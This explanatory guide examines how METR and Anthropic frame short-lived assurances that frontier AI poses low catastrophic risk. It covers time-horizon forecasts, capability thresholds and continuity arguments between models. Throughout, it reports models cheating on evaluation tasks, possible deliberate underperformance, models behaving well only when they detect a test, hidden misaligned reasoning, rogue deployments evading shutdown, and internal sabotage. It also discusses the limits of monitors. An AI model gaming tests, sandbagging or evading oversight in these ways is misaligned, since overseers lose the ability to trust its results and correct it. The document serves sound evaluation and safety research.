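# How to Evaluate Short-Horizon Assurances That Frontier AI Poses No Catastrophic Risk

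## What is a short-horizon safety assurance?

A short-horizon safety assurance is a statement that catastrophic risk from frontier models is absent or low, and it covers only a named model, the next model or a short period. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the leading GPT models from OpenAI and Claude models from Anthropic. Developers give these assurances about their own models, and outside evaluators give them about models that developers let them test. When an assurance expires, a new one usually replaces it.

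### The parts of an assurance

In November 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. METR concluded that "if trends hold, further development would pose low risk for these threat models" over the next six months. To understand this assurance, a reader needs to know who made it, which dangers and models it covers, how long it applies, how much risk counts as "low", which trends have to hold and what evidence supports it.

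Companies give METR access to their models, but it takes no payment for its evaluations, as it notes in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. However, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR reported that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

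A threat model is a specified route by which an AI system could lead to catastrophe, and the phrase "these threat models" limits the claim to the two METR considered. In the first, AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise set off a runaway process in which AI improves AI. In the second, which METR calls rogue replication, AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans. METR regards both as precursors to an AI takeover, in which AI defeats or disempowers human governments. Researchers widely dispute how likely that is. METR did not assess misuse by people, chemical or biological weapons, persuasion, or whether the model's own goals were safe. It also left out sabotage by AI systems inside the company that builds them, which it had covered in its report on GPT-5 three months earlier, because it had found the boundaries of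 that threat harder to define. The November finding was therefore narrower than the August one, though both were reassuring.

The assurance covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and any model OpenAI might build in the following six months, released or not, but METR made no claim about other developers. METR included models beyond the one it tested because both dangers could arise inside a company before any public release.

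The six months were the assurance period, which is the time or range of models that an assurance is meant to cover. In August, METR had instead defined the period as covering further improvements no larger than the step from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5, but it dropped this definition as circular. An assurance that applies only to modest improvements lapses as soon as a larger one arrives, which is when people most need it. With a calendar date, everyone can at least see when the assurance ends.

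METR called the risk from further development "low" and the overall risk of takeover from OpenAI's on-trend systems "very low", but attached no probability to either. One reader may take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred, and another may take it to mean one in a hundred thousand.

METR's conclusion depended on several conditions. METR set aside trend breaks, which are jumps in capability that extrapolation from past models would not have predicted. An algorithmic breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power could cause one. METR also relied on assertions from OpenAI that it did not verify, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities and that OpenAI had shared any internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

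METR used several kinds of evidence. It measured the model's task time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. METR projected this figure forward and considered even the projected level too low for either threat. It also read samples of the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Finally, it considered how AI agents perform outside tests, where systems that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

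### Catastrophic risk and capability thresholds

The meaning of "catastrophic risk" varies across these statements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the term for the very worst that advanced AI might do, such as threatening humanity's existence or causing the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and explicitly declines to adopt a definition from any statute. Laws set more exact and much lower thresholds. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An accident could easily meet that threshold without coming close to destabilising the world, so a developer that calls catastrophic risk "very low" in Anthropic's sense has said little about risk in California's sense.

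Threat models turn the general term into something people can examine. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with four:

| Threat model | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| An AI system sabotages the organisation that uses it, in ways that make later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research so fast that it upsets the balance of power or produces further dangers | Very low |
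| People with few resources use AI to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-equipped teams use AI to make new weapons, with damage potentially far beyond that of COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

For each threat, Anthropic also describes what would make it more or less likely. It considers serious sabotage very unlikely where AI models cannot reliably do complex technical work and humans review what they do, but highly plausible where models do the work of senior engineers with very little oversight. The rating therefore depends on how people use the model as well as on the model itself, so a company could undermine its own assurance by giving an unchanged model more freedom.

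A frontier safety policy sets out how a developer will test for such dangers and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. These policies centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment.

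Anthropic, for example, counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, uses levels named High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement.

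OpenAI released those models anyway, with additional safeguards. A developer whose model is below a threshold can argue that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to argue that something will stop the model, or its users, from doing it. Anthropic's four ratings rely on both arguments. It gave automated research a "very low" rating because it thought Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the work. The same model had high levels of biological and chemical knowledge, so the rating for known weapons rested on filters that block dangerous requests, checks of privileged users and security against theft. A claim of inability goes out of date when a better model appears, but a claim about safeguards can fail without a new model, as soon as somebody finds a reliable way around the filters.

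### Three kinds of claim

Short-horizon safety assurances are about different things, so different evidence would refute them. The invented examples below all concern the same ability and differ only in scope.

| Kind of claim | Invented example | What would prove it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About an existing model | "Larch 3, our new model, cannot run a month-long research project unaided." | Larch 3 runs one, whether this week or two years from now |
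| About the next models or months | "Nothing we build before 1 June will be able to run a month-long research project unaided." | Any model that the company builds before 1 June can do it, released or not |
| Dated denial | "No AI will run a month-long research project unaided before 2030." | Any system, from any developer, does it before 2030 |

The claim about Larch 3 looks the safest because the model exists and people can test it. Its weak point is elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do. If the model fails a test, the testers may just not have tried hard enough. Claims about existing models can also rely partly on what earlier models were like, as they did in two evaluations in June. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on so many tasks that its measured task time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating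 counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of its figures robust, but still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. METR (2026) also ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, but thought it likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

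Nobody can test a claim about the coming months when it is made, because the models don't exist yet. A conditional claim can also stay true while failing to protect anyone. METR's sentence applied only if the trend held, so it would have remained true even if OpenAI had made an algorithmic breakthrough in January 2026 and built a system capable of rogue replication. People who had relied on it for protection would have been no better off. Such a condition keeps the speaker accurate, but it is useful to everyone else only if someone is checking whether it still holds.

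A dated denial covers every developer in the world and usually concerns an ability, not risk. It can turn out false without anyone being harmed, or true even though a catastrophe happens in some other way. A single counterexample refutes it immediately, but it can't be confirmed until the date arrives.

Statements that a risk is "low" are hard to check, whichever models they cover, because they are claims about probability. Six months without a disaster is consistent with a risk of one in ten thousand and also with a risk of one in ten, and even a disaster would not strictly show that the risk had been high. People can check the underlying claim about ability or safeguards if the speaker has spelled it out.

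These kinds of claim are easy to confuse. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not in its view meet the threshold for automated AI research, though it called this assessment uncertain. A day later it told investors that the company had met the same threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is going. The word "expect" in Anthropic's definition allows the company to meet the threshold even if its current model does not. Someone who read only the first statement could have understood Mythos 5.2 accurately and still had a poor idea of what was coming.

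### Why assurances are short, and what makes them rolling

Assurance periods are short partly because of safety policies. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it must write a separate analysis if it publicly releases a markedly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The interval also depends on how long testing takes. Anthropic originally allowed three months between rounds of evaluation, finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 moved to six months so that its staff would not have to rush elicitation.

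The other part is the speed of change. In its November 2025 evaluation, METR used two estimates of how fast task time horizons grow: a doubling every seven months over the long run, and every four months more recently. Over six months, these give growth of about 1.8 times and 2.8 times, close enough for one argument to cover both. Over two years, they give about 11 times and 64 times. A small disagreement about the pace thus becomes a very large one about what models will be able to do, so an evaluator who wants to draw firm conclusions has to keep the period short.

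Progress has since sped up, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The evaluators used internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. At double the earlier rate, a six-month assurance has to cover as much progress as a one-year assurance did before.

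A short-horizon assurance becomes a rolling assurance when a new one replaces it each time it expires. METR's November 2025 finding renewed the one in its August report on GPT-5. METR wrote that it "again" found low risk, and it moved the period forward. Anthropic has also issued a series of assurances. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of sabotage from the models in use that summer "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 in almost the same words in February 2026. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

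A renewed assurance need not repeat the previous one, and the speaker may even expect the next to be less reassuring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against countermeasures. It expected that robustness to increase substantially "in the coming months" and tentatively planned to look again in late 2026.

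A reader can evaluate each of these statements separately, but a long series of them raises three further questions: whether many periods of low risk add up to a high risk, how accurate past rolling assurances and dated denials have been, and how much a good record proves.

Careful assessors already disagree about how much evidence is enough. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

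## How is a six-month assurance put together?

METR reached its November 2025 finding about OpenAI in three stages. It measured how capable GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was, projected that measurement to April 2026, and judged whether a system at that level could cause the harm described in either of METR's two threat models. The first two stages are statistical, while the third relies on METR's own judgement of what AI agents can do outside a test.

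The finding replaced the August one, in which METR judged both dangers very unlikely after one more step as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR put GPT-5's task time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and a commenter in tdko's forum thread lists o3 at 92 minutes, so the step was a factor of about 1.5. A second step of that size would have reached about 3 hours 25 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 minutes, so it stayed within the August assurance, and METR used it as the starting point for the next one.

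### Measuring the model

To measure a task time horizon, METR needs a set of tasks and the time skilled people take to complete each one. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it used 170 tasks, ranging from brief software actions to day-long machine learning research problems. METR timed human contractors on most of them and averaged the times of the successful attempts. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, usually several times each, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

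METR then fits a curve to the passes and fails. The formula that METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling choices amounts to this:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever β is. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, and gives less weight to individual tasks from large families of similar tasks.

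The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this was about 30 minutes, which together with the 50% figure implies a β of roughly 0.8. At that β, the curve puts the model's chance of completing an eight-hour task at about 30% and a 20-hour task at about one in six.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than somebody who already knows the project.

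METR used a bootstrap to get its 95% interval of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It resampled its data at random many times, so that some tasks appeared twice and others not at all, and refitted the curve each time. Much of the spread came from the choice of tasks. Because every model faces the same tasks, METR can rank two models more confidently than it can estimate either one's time horizon.

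The interval does not account for errors in the task lengths. METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, and 29% of the lengths in the new version are expert estimates (Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). METR believes about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

In November, METR also considered why its estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes might be too low. Its reviewers had marked 14 of 385 runs as failures because the model cheated by exploiting the test. Counting those runs as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out seven tasks that seemed broken would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Both changes together gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR called this "far from concerning", but 17.4 hours is higher than the worst case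 it later projected for the following April.

Other checks were more reassuring. The model did worse when METR ran it in OpenAI's own Codex software, and it failed all five attempts at each of two projects that METR thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours.

METR did this work quickly. It first got access to an early version of the model on November 4. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, so it collected its main results after that. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

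### Projecting the result to April 2026

METR's projection assumes that time horizons grow exponentially. When METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, they lie close to a straight line. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a competing hypothesis, reports that the line accounts for 98% of the variation. If growth is slowing, the projection will be too high, which is safe for an upper bound. It would be dangerous to miss growth that is speeding up, because the projection would then be too low.

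METR made the projection in three steps:

1. It redrew its data many times. From each redraw it estimated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past years, and what the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was.
2. It extended each growth rate forward from that horizon, but started the clock 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use before the release.
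3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of all the projections, which is the value that only one projection in 40 exceeded.

The 60-day shift raises the projection by about 40% if horizons double every four months. METR chose 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information that made it more confident about the right figure, but readers can't check that information.

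The projected worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR believed that most other projections of this kind would stay below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its ceiling. That ceiling also covers the short gap between April and May 19, when the six months from publication ended. Another month of growth, with the horizon doubling every four months, would raise the worst case to about 16 hours.

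The "worst case" in this calculation is the 97.5th percentile, which allows for uncertainty about the starting point and past growth but assumes that growth will follow its past pattern. METR acknowledged that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months, so it had little evidence of how well they worked.

METR's tasks could also barely measure a horizon as long as the one it was projecting. METR imagined an agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. Even this agent had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

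A later reanalysis suggests that past growth may overstate future growth. Nguyen and Fithian studied 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so its successors passed through most of this easy range, and METR's growth rates include those gains. That would tend to make the November projection too high. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

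### From 20 hours to "low risk"

A model with a horizon below 20 hours would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert programmer more than 20 hours. METR's examples included rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it and setting up a language model service that survives hardware failures. METR also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so agents would fail at day-long tasks more than a fifth of the time.

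METR then argued that tests like its own overstate what AI agents can do, because test tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work is messier. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were speeding them up. When METR gave an AI agent a few of the same tasks, its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. METR therefore treated the projected horizon as an upper limit on what agents could do in practice. But the trial used tools from early 2025, and METR called the result a snapshot. The November argument depended on the gap between tests and real work persisting in models that did not yet exist.

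For AI research, the argument depends on how long people spend checking the AI's work. Suppose a programming task takes a researcher 100 hours by hand. For a tenfold speed-up, it can take at most 10 hours of human time. If reading, understanding and correcting the AI's code takes 12 hours, the speed-up can't exceed about eight times, even if the AI writes the code instantly. METR thought that, at least in some areas, careful checking takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. Tenfold acceleration would then require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little oversight, and METR expected the agents to be too unreliable for that.

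Rogue replication is harder in a different way, because people such as police and fraud investigators would try to stop it. METR expected that an AI would therefore need to be far more reliable, in far more complex operations, than METR projected it would be. After also allowing for the gap between tests and the real world, METR considered replication very unlikely within the six months.

Both arguments are plausible, but neither identifies the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous. METR stated that a 20-hour horizon was below what it considered necessary for catastrophe, but did not say what horizon would be enough. Readers therefore cannot calculate the safety margin, meaning the gap between a model's measured ability and the ability that catastrophe would require.

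### What METR took on trust and what it left out

METR collected OpenAI's unverified assertions through an "assurance checklist" that METR had introduced for GPT-5 in August. Lucas Sato of METR later explained that the published GPT-5 report omitted details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that the omissions did not affect the conclusions. In November, METR sent OpenAI the checklist questions one day after gaining access to the model and received answers to the most critical ones five days later.

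The assertions supported different parts of the argument:

| What OpenAI asserted | What would follow if it were false |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities | The measured horizon would be too low, and so would the projection |
| Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | METR could not take innocent-looking reasoning as a good sign |
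| The measured abilities fitted the trend in effective training compute | The model might already be a trend break |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and some human oversight applied to its security-critical work | The model might have easy ways to sabotage evidence or security |
| Confidential information bearing on the projection | METR would have less reason to believe the 20-hour ceiling |

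Some of these claims are essential to the assurance. METR had a little evidence of its own about the first two. It examined 81 records of the model's work that included its written reasoning, and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming on purpose. But METR described the sample as very limited, and the automated monitor that helped with the search had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test.

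METR treated the absence of a trend break differently. It said it hoped to work with developers to catch future trend breaks early, but it did not ask the reader to believe that a breakthrough was unlikely, and it did not estimate the chance of one.

Sabotage inside AI companies bears more directly on METR's conclusion about takeover than the other dangers METR excluded. METR warned that undetected sabotage could make it harder for people to prevent a takeover later, even if no AI system had first sped up research tenfold or replicated itself.

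### The forecast against later measurements

METR later measured several newer models. The last two from OpenAI that it scored before May 2026 were GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Aigazine reported METR's result for GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently before METR corrected a statistical error in March that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. Smith reported two results for GPT-5.4 in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*.

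| Model | Developer | Date of METR's first published result | 50% horizon, cheating counted as failure | 50% horizon, cheating counted as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min (old tasks) | About 3 h 50 min (old tasks) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | About 6.5 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min (corrected) | – |
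| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | April 2026 | About 5.7 h | About 13 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | May 2026 (tested in March) | At least 16 h | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | About 11.3 h | More than 270 h |

By METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 each scored about half the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. This only mildly supports the method. If the method was sound, its bound had a 97.5% chance of holding, but a much cruder method could also have produced a bound that held.

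The pace of growth is more informative. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 about three and a half months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If horizons had doubled every seven months, GPT-5.4's would have been about 3.8 hours, and if they had doubled every four months, it would have been about 5 hours. METR measured 5.7 hours, which is higher than both.

In January 2026, however, METR replaced the tasks behind the November forecast with a collection of 228, which included more long tasks and dropped some flawed ones. It stopped calculating horizons on the old collection with models from November 2025, so nobody can score the forecast on exactly the tasks METR used to make it. Some of the apparent growth between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.4 may come from the change of tasks.

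Long horizons also depend heavily on how METR fits its curve. METR found that if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. This is because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches the 50% mark at a longer task length. Leaving out METR's public tasks cuts the same model's estimated horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered the horizons of recent models, so they would put OpenAI's models even further below the bound.

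Cheating is a bigger problem for the forecast, because counting it as success puts GPT-5.4 almost exactly at the worst case. METR has good reason to count cheating as failure when it wants to know whether a model can do the work. But a model that gets around a test has shown some ability, and that ability could be useful in a threat like rogue replication.

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March, within the six months, and it exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes. This does not refute the forecast, which METR based on the growth of OpenAI's models and limited to OpenAI. But a reader who took the November bound as a ceiling for the whole industry would have been wrong within about four months. METR could not say how far the model exceeded the bound, because it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

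The public figures are also incomplete for OpenAI's own models. The assurance covered unreleased models, but METR's table of time horizons covers only public ones. METR also warns against reading the table as a full record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the table still had no figure for GPT-5.5.

### Whether the safety conclusion held

The forecast of horizons could have been right and the conclusion about risk wrong, or the reverse. The best evidence about the conclusion comes from METR's study of internal models at OpenAI and three other companies in February and March 2026.

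One part of the November reasoning had already weakened by then. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes agents that completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to check. In MirrorCode, a test METR developed with the research organisation Epoch AI, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. They succeeded at some that would take people weeks. In November, METR had listed a similar task, rebuilding a Flash game by interacting with it, as one that agents would probably still fail more often than not. The forecast may have been right for the average task but too low for this kind of task.

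The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents, the abilities that rogue replication would need most. METR concluded that the agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. This supports the November conclusion on replication. METR did find small rogue deployments plausible, but these are closer to sabotage inside AI companies, which it had left out in November. The earlier assurance could therefore hold without covering them.

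The conclusion on AI research also seems to have held. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, did not reach the High level for AI self-improvement under its policy. A developer's assessment of its own product is weak evidence, but METR's June assessment of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol supports the same conclusion.

METR did not renew the assurance in its original form. Its list of evaluations shows no report devoted to one OpenAI model between November 19, 2025 and June 26, 2026, though it published its study of the four companies on May 19, the day the six months ran out. In the June report, METR assessed only GPT-5.6 Sol and made no six-month projection. Its interval for the model's time horizon was 5 to 40 hours under the usual scoring. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours, far too wide to support another projection like November's.

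## How is a safety judgement carried over from one model to the next?

METR's November assurance covered future models by projecting a trend. A developer can also assess one model thoroughly and then argue that its successor is similar enough for the same judgement to apply. This is the argument from continuity, and it has three premises:

1. The earlier model posed little risk.
2. The new model resembles it in every respect that mattered to that judgement.
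3. Nothing else that the judgement depended on, such as the company's security or the way people use the model, has changed for the worse.

Carrying over a safety judgement from the previous model saves work and draws on evidence that no test can supply. Before a release, a developer knows the new model only from tests and a short period of internal use, but may have observed public use of the previous model for months.

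Anthropic (2025) used the argument twice in its pilot report on sabotage. It compared Claude Opus 4 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to support its judgement that Opus 4 posed very little risk. It then extended that judgement to Opus 4's successor, Opus 4.1, by comparing the two.

### From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4

By the time Anthropic wrote the report, its staff and customers had used Sonnet 3.7 very widely, and researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous goals in it. Nobody had seen it make a viable attempt at serious sabotage. When Anthropic tried to make it scheme, it was bad at hiding what it was doing. Opus 4 was only moderately different, so Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the new model could scheme well enough to defeat every safeguard without testers ever catching it.

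Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, and Anthropic counted this unreliability as a reason for reassurance. A deceptive model might fail on purpose, but Anthropic replied, with similar reasoning, that reliability had improved gradually from model to model. For Opus 4 to be only pretending to be unreliable, models would have had to go quickly from real unreliability to high reliability, and also acquire the skill and the inclination to hide it.

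Whether the safety judgement carries over depends on how different the two models were. Anthropic estimated the difference in effective compute, which is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance if its algorithms had not changed. Anthropic removed the figure from the public version, and METR saw it but could not directly verify it.

### From Opus 4 to Opus 4.1

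Anthropic warned that its judgement would not automatically extend to similar models, because alignment (whether a model has the goals its developer intended) is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. It therefore listed 13 load-bearing claims, which are premises whose failure would undo the assurance. For each, it described at least one event that would cast doubt on the claim, and then checked whether the claim held for Opus 4.1. Six of them show how this worked:

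| Load-bearing claim | Event that would cast doubt on it | Anthropic's finding for Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has audited the alignment of every widely used model | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model begins | A shorter audit found no major new concern |
| The model has no new abilities that could defeat the audit | Reasoning improves on Opus 4 by at least three months of early-2025 progress | Moderate gain in general ability, none on a test of covert sabotage |
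| The model is not far weaker than its scale and training suggest | Scores on risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning, then fall without a clear explanation | Performance matched expectations |
| Humans take part in all critical safety and security research | The model does nearly all the important work in one area, and no expert regularly reviews it in depth | No change |
| No major government relies on a Claude model so heavily that it could sway high-stakes decisions | Credible reports that a government using Claude relies on any language model in this way | No change |
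| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last covered model, or an equivalent jump in pretraining | Moderate improvement, with some details redacted |

Such a list shows outsiders which events should make them stop relying on the assurance. The third claim is there because falling scores might mean that a model has started to hide its abilities.

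For six of the 13 claims, Anthropic said only that the release of Opus 4.1 did not change anything. That is reasonable, since releasing a model does not by itself alter how governments make decisions. But someone still has to check such claims between releases, and Anthropic expected the passage of time to complicate later comparisons. Opus 4.1 avoided this problem because it came out before Anthropic had finished the report.

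METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the assurance covered Opus 4.1. This judgement relied on redacted information, so the public has to trust METR and Anthropic about how much the two models differ.

### Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and the problem of delay

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 before it finished the report, but it did not extend the judgement to them. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable than Opus 4, and both models were more likely to detect that they were being tested. This weakens an alignment audit, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Anthropic thought the report would need at least minor revisions to cover the two new models.

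Anthropic concluded that its argument about Opus 4 did not settle whether Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 was dangerous. The list of claims that the argument depended on therefore worked as intended, but on the day it was published, the report did not cover two of the models that people were already using.

Anthropic stopped collecting most of its evidence on August 20, 2025, and finalised the report 67 days later. Bowman and colleagues explained that they had put completeness ahead of speed, and that Opus 4 was Anthropic's most capable model when they began drafting.

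Some of that time went into outside review, which improved the report. Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide misaligned thoughts, and Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The number of significant issues on METR's list fell from six to three, and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine. A faster report would have been more current, but it would have contained a mistake about its evidence.

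The same problem came up in February 2026, when Anthropic's Risk Report treated Claude Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable model. Commenters in the forum thread *joanv's shortform* pointed out that Anthropic had given its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, which they believed was also the day it published the report. Anthropic's policy required the report to cover an internal model only if the company had determined that the model could pose significantly more risk than its public ones, so leaving out Mythos Preview may have been allowed. Even so, people who read the report that day learned about Opus 4.6 just as Anthropic's staff were starting to use a much more capable model.

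Anthropic published a separate assessment of Mythos Preview on April 7. On April 27, METR sent Anthropic its independent review of the February report's section on automated research. METR noted in a footnote that neither the section nor the review applied to Mythos Preview.

### When the models are less alike

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 uses the company's experience with Opus 4.5 as evidence that the new model is unlikely to have dangerous goals. The report cautions that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and cannot show in advance that all of Anthropic's future models will be safe. The argument works only if the developer has experience with a similarly trained model that is not dramatically less capable, and if close study of that model has produced no significant warning signs. The report notes that even then, tampering with the training data could give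 two otherwise similar models very different goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. METR wanted experimental evidence, such as earlier cases in which changes of that size had left a model's alignment much the same. While measuring the models' task time horizons, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. This comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and different methods of detecting cheating for the two models. METR classed its objection to the continuity argument as minor because it did not expect the overall conclusion to change.

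METR's objection to the new list of load-bearing claims was more serious. Anthropic had dropped the claim that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. METR wanted it restored, because another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic had predicted in the same report that users of Opus 4.6 would include some other frontier AI developers, so outsiders had good reason to watch that claim. METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk was also low for other models within the report's scope, whereas it had agreed without that qualification in its review of the pilot report.

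In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight for Mythos Preview than before because the gain in capability over Opus 4.6 was larger than the gains between earlier releases. It also left out the table of load-bearing claims and wrote that it would probably redo its analysis for any training run that could plausibly change its assessment. A fresh analysis is better than a judgement carried over from an earlier model, but without the table outsiders have no list of events to watch for.

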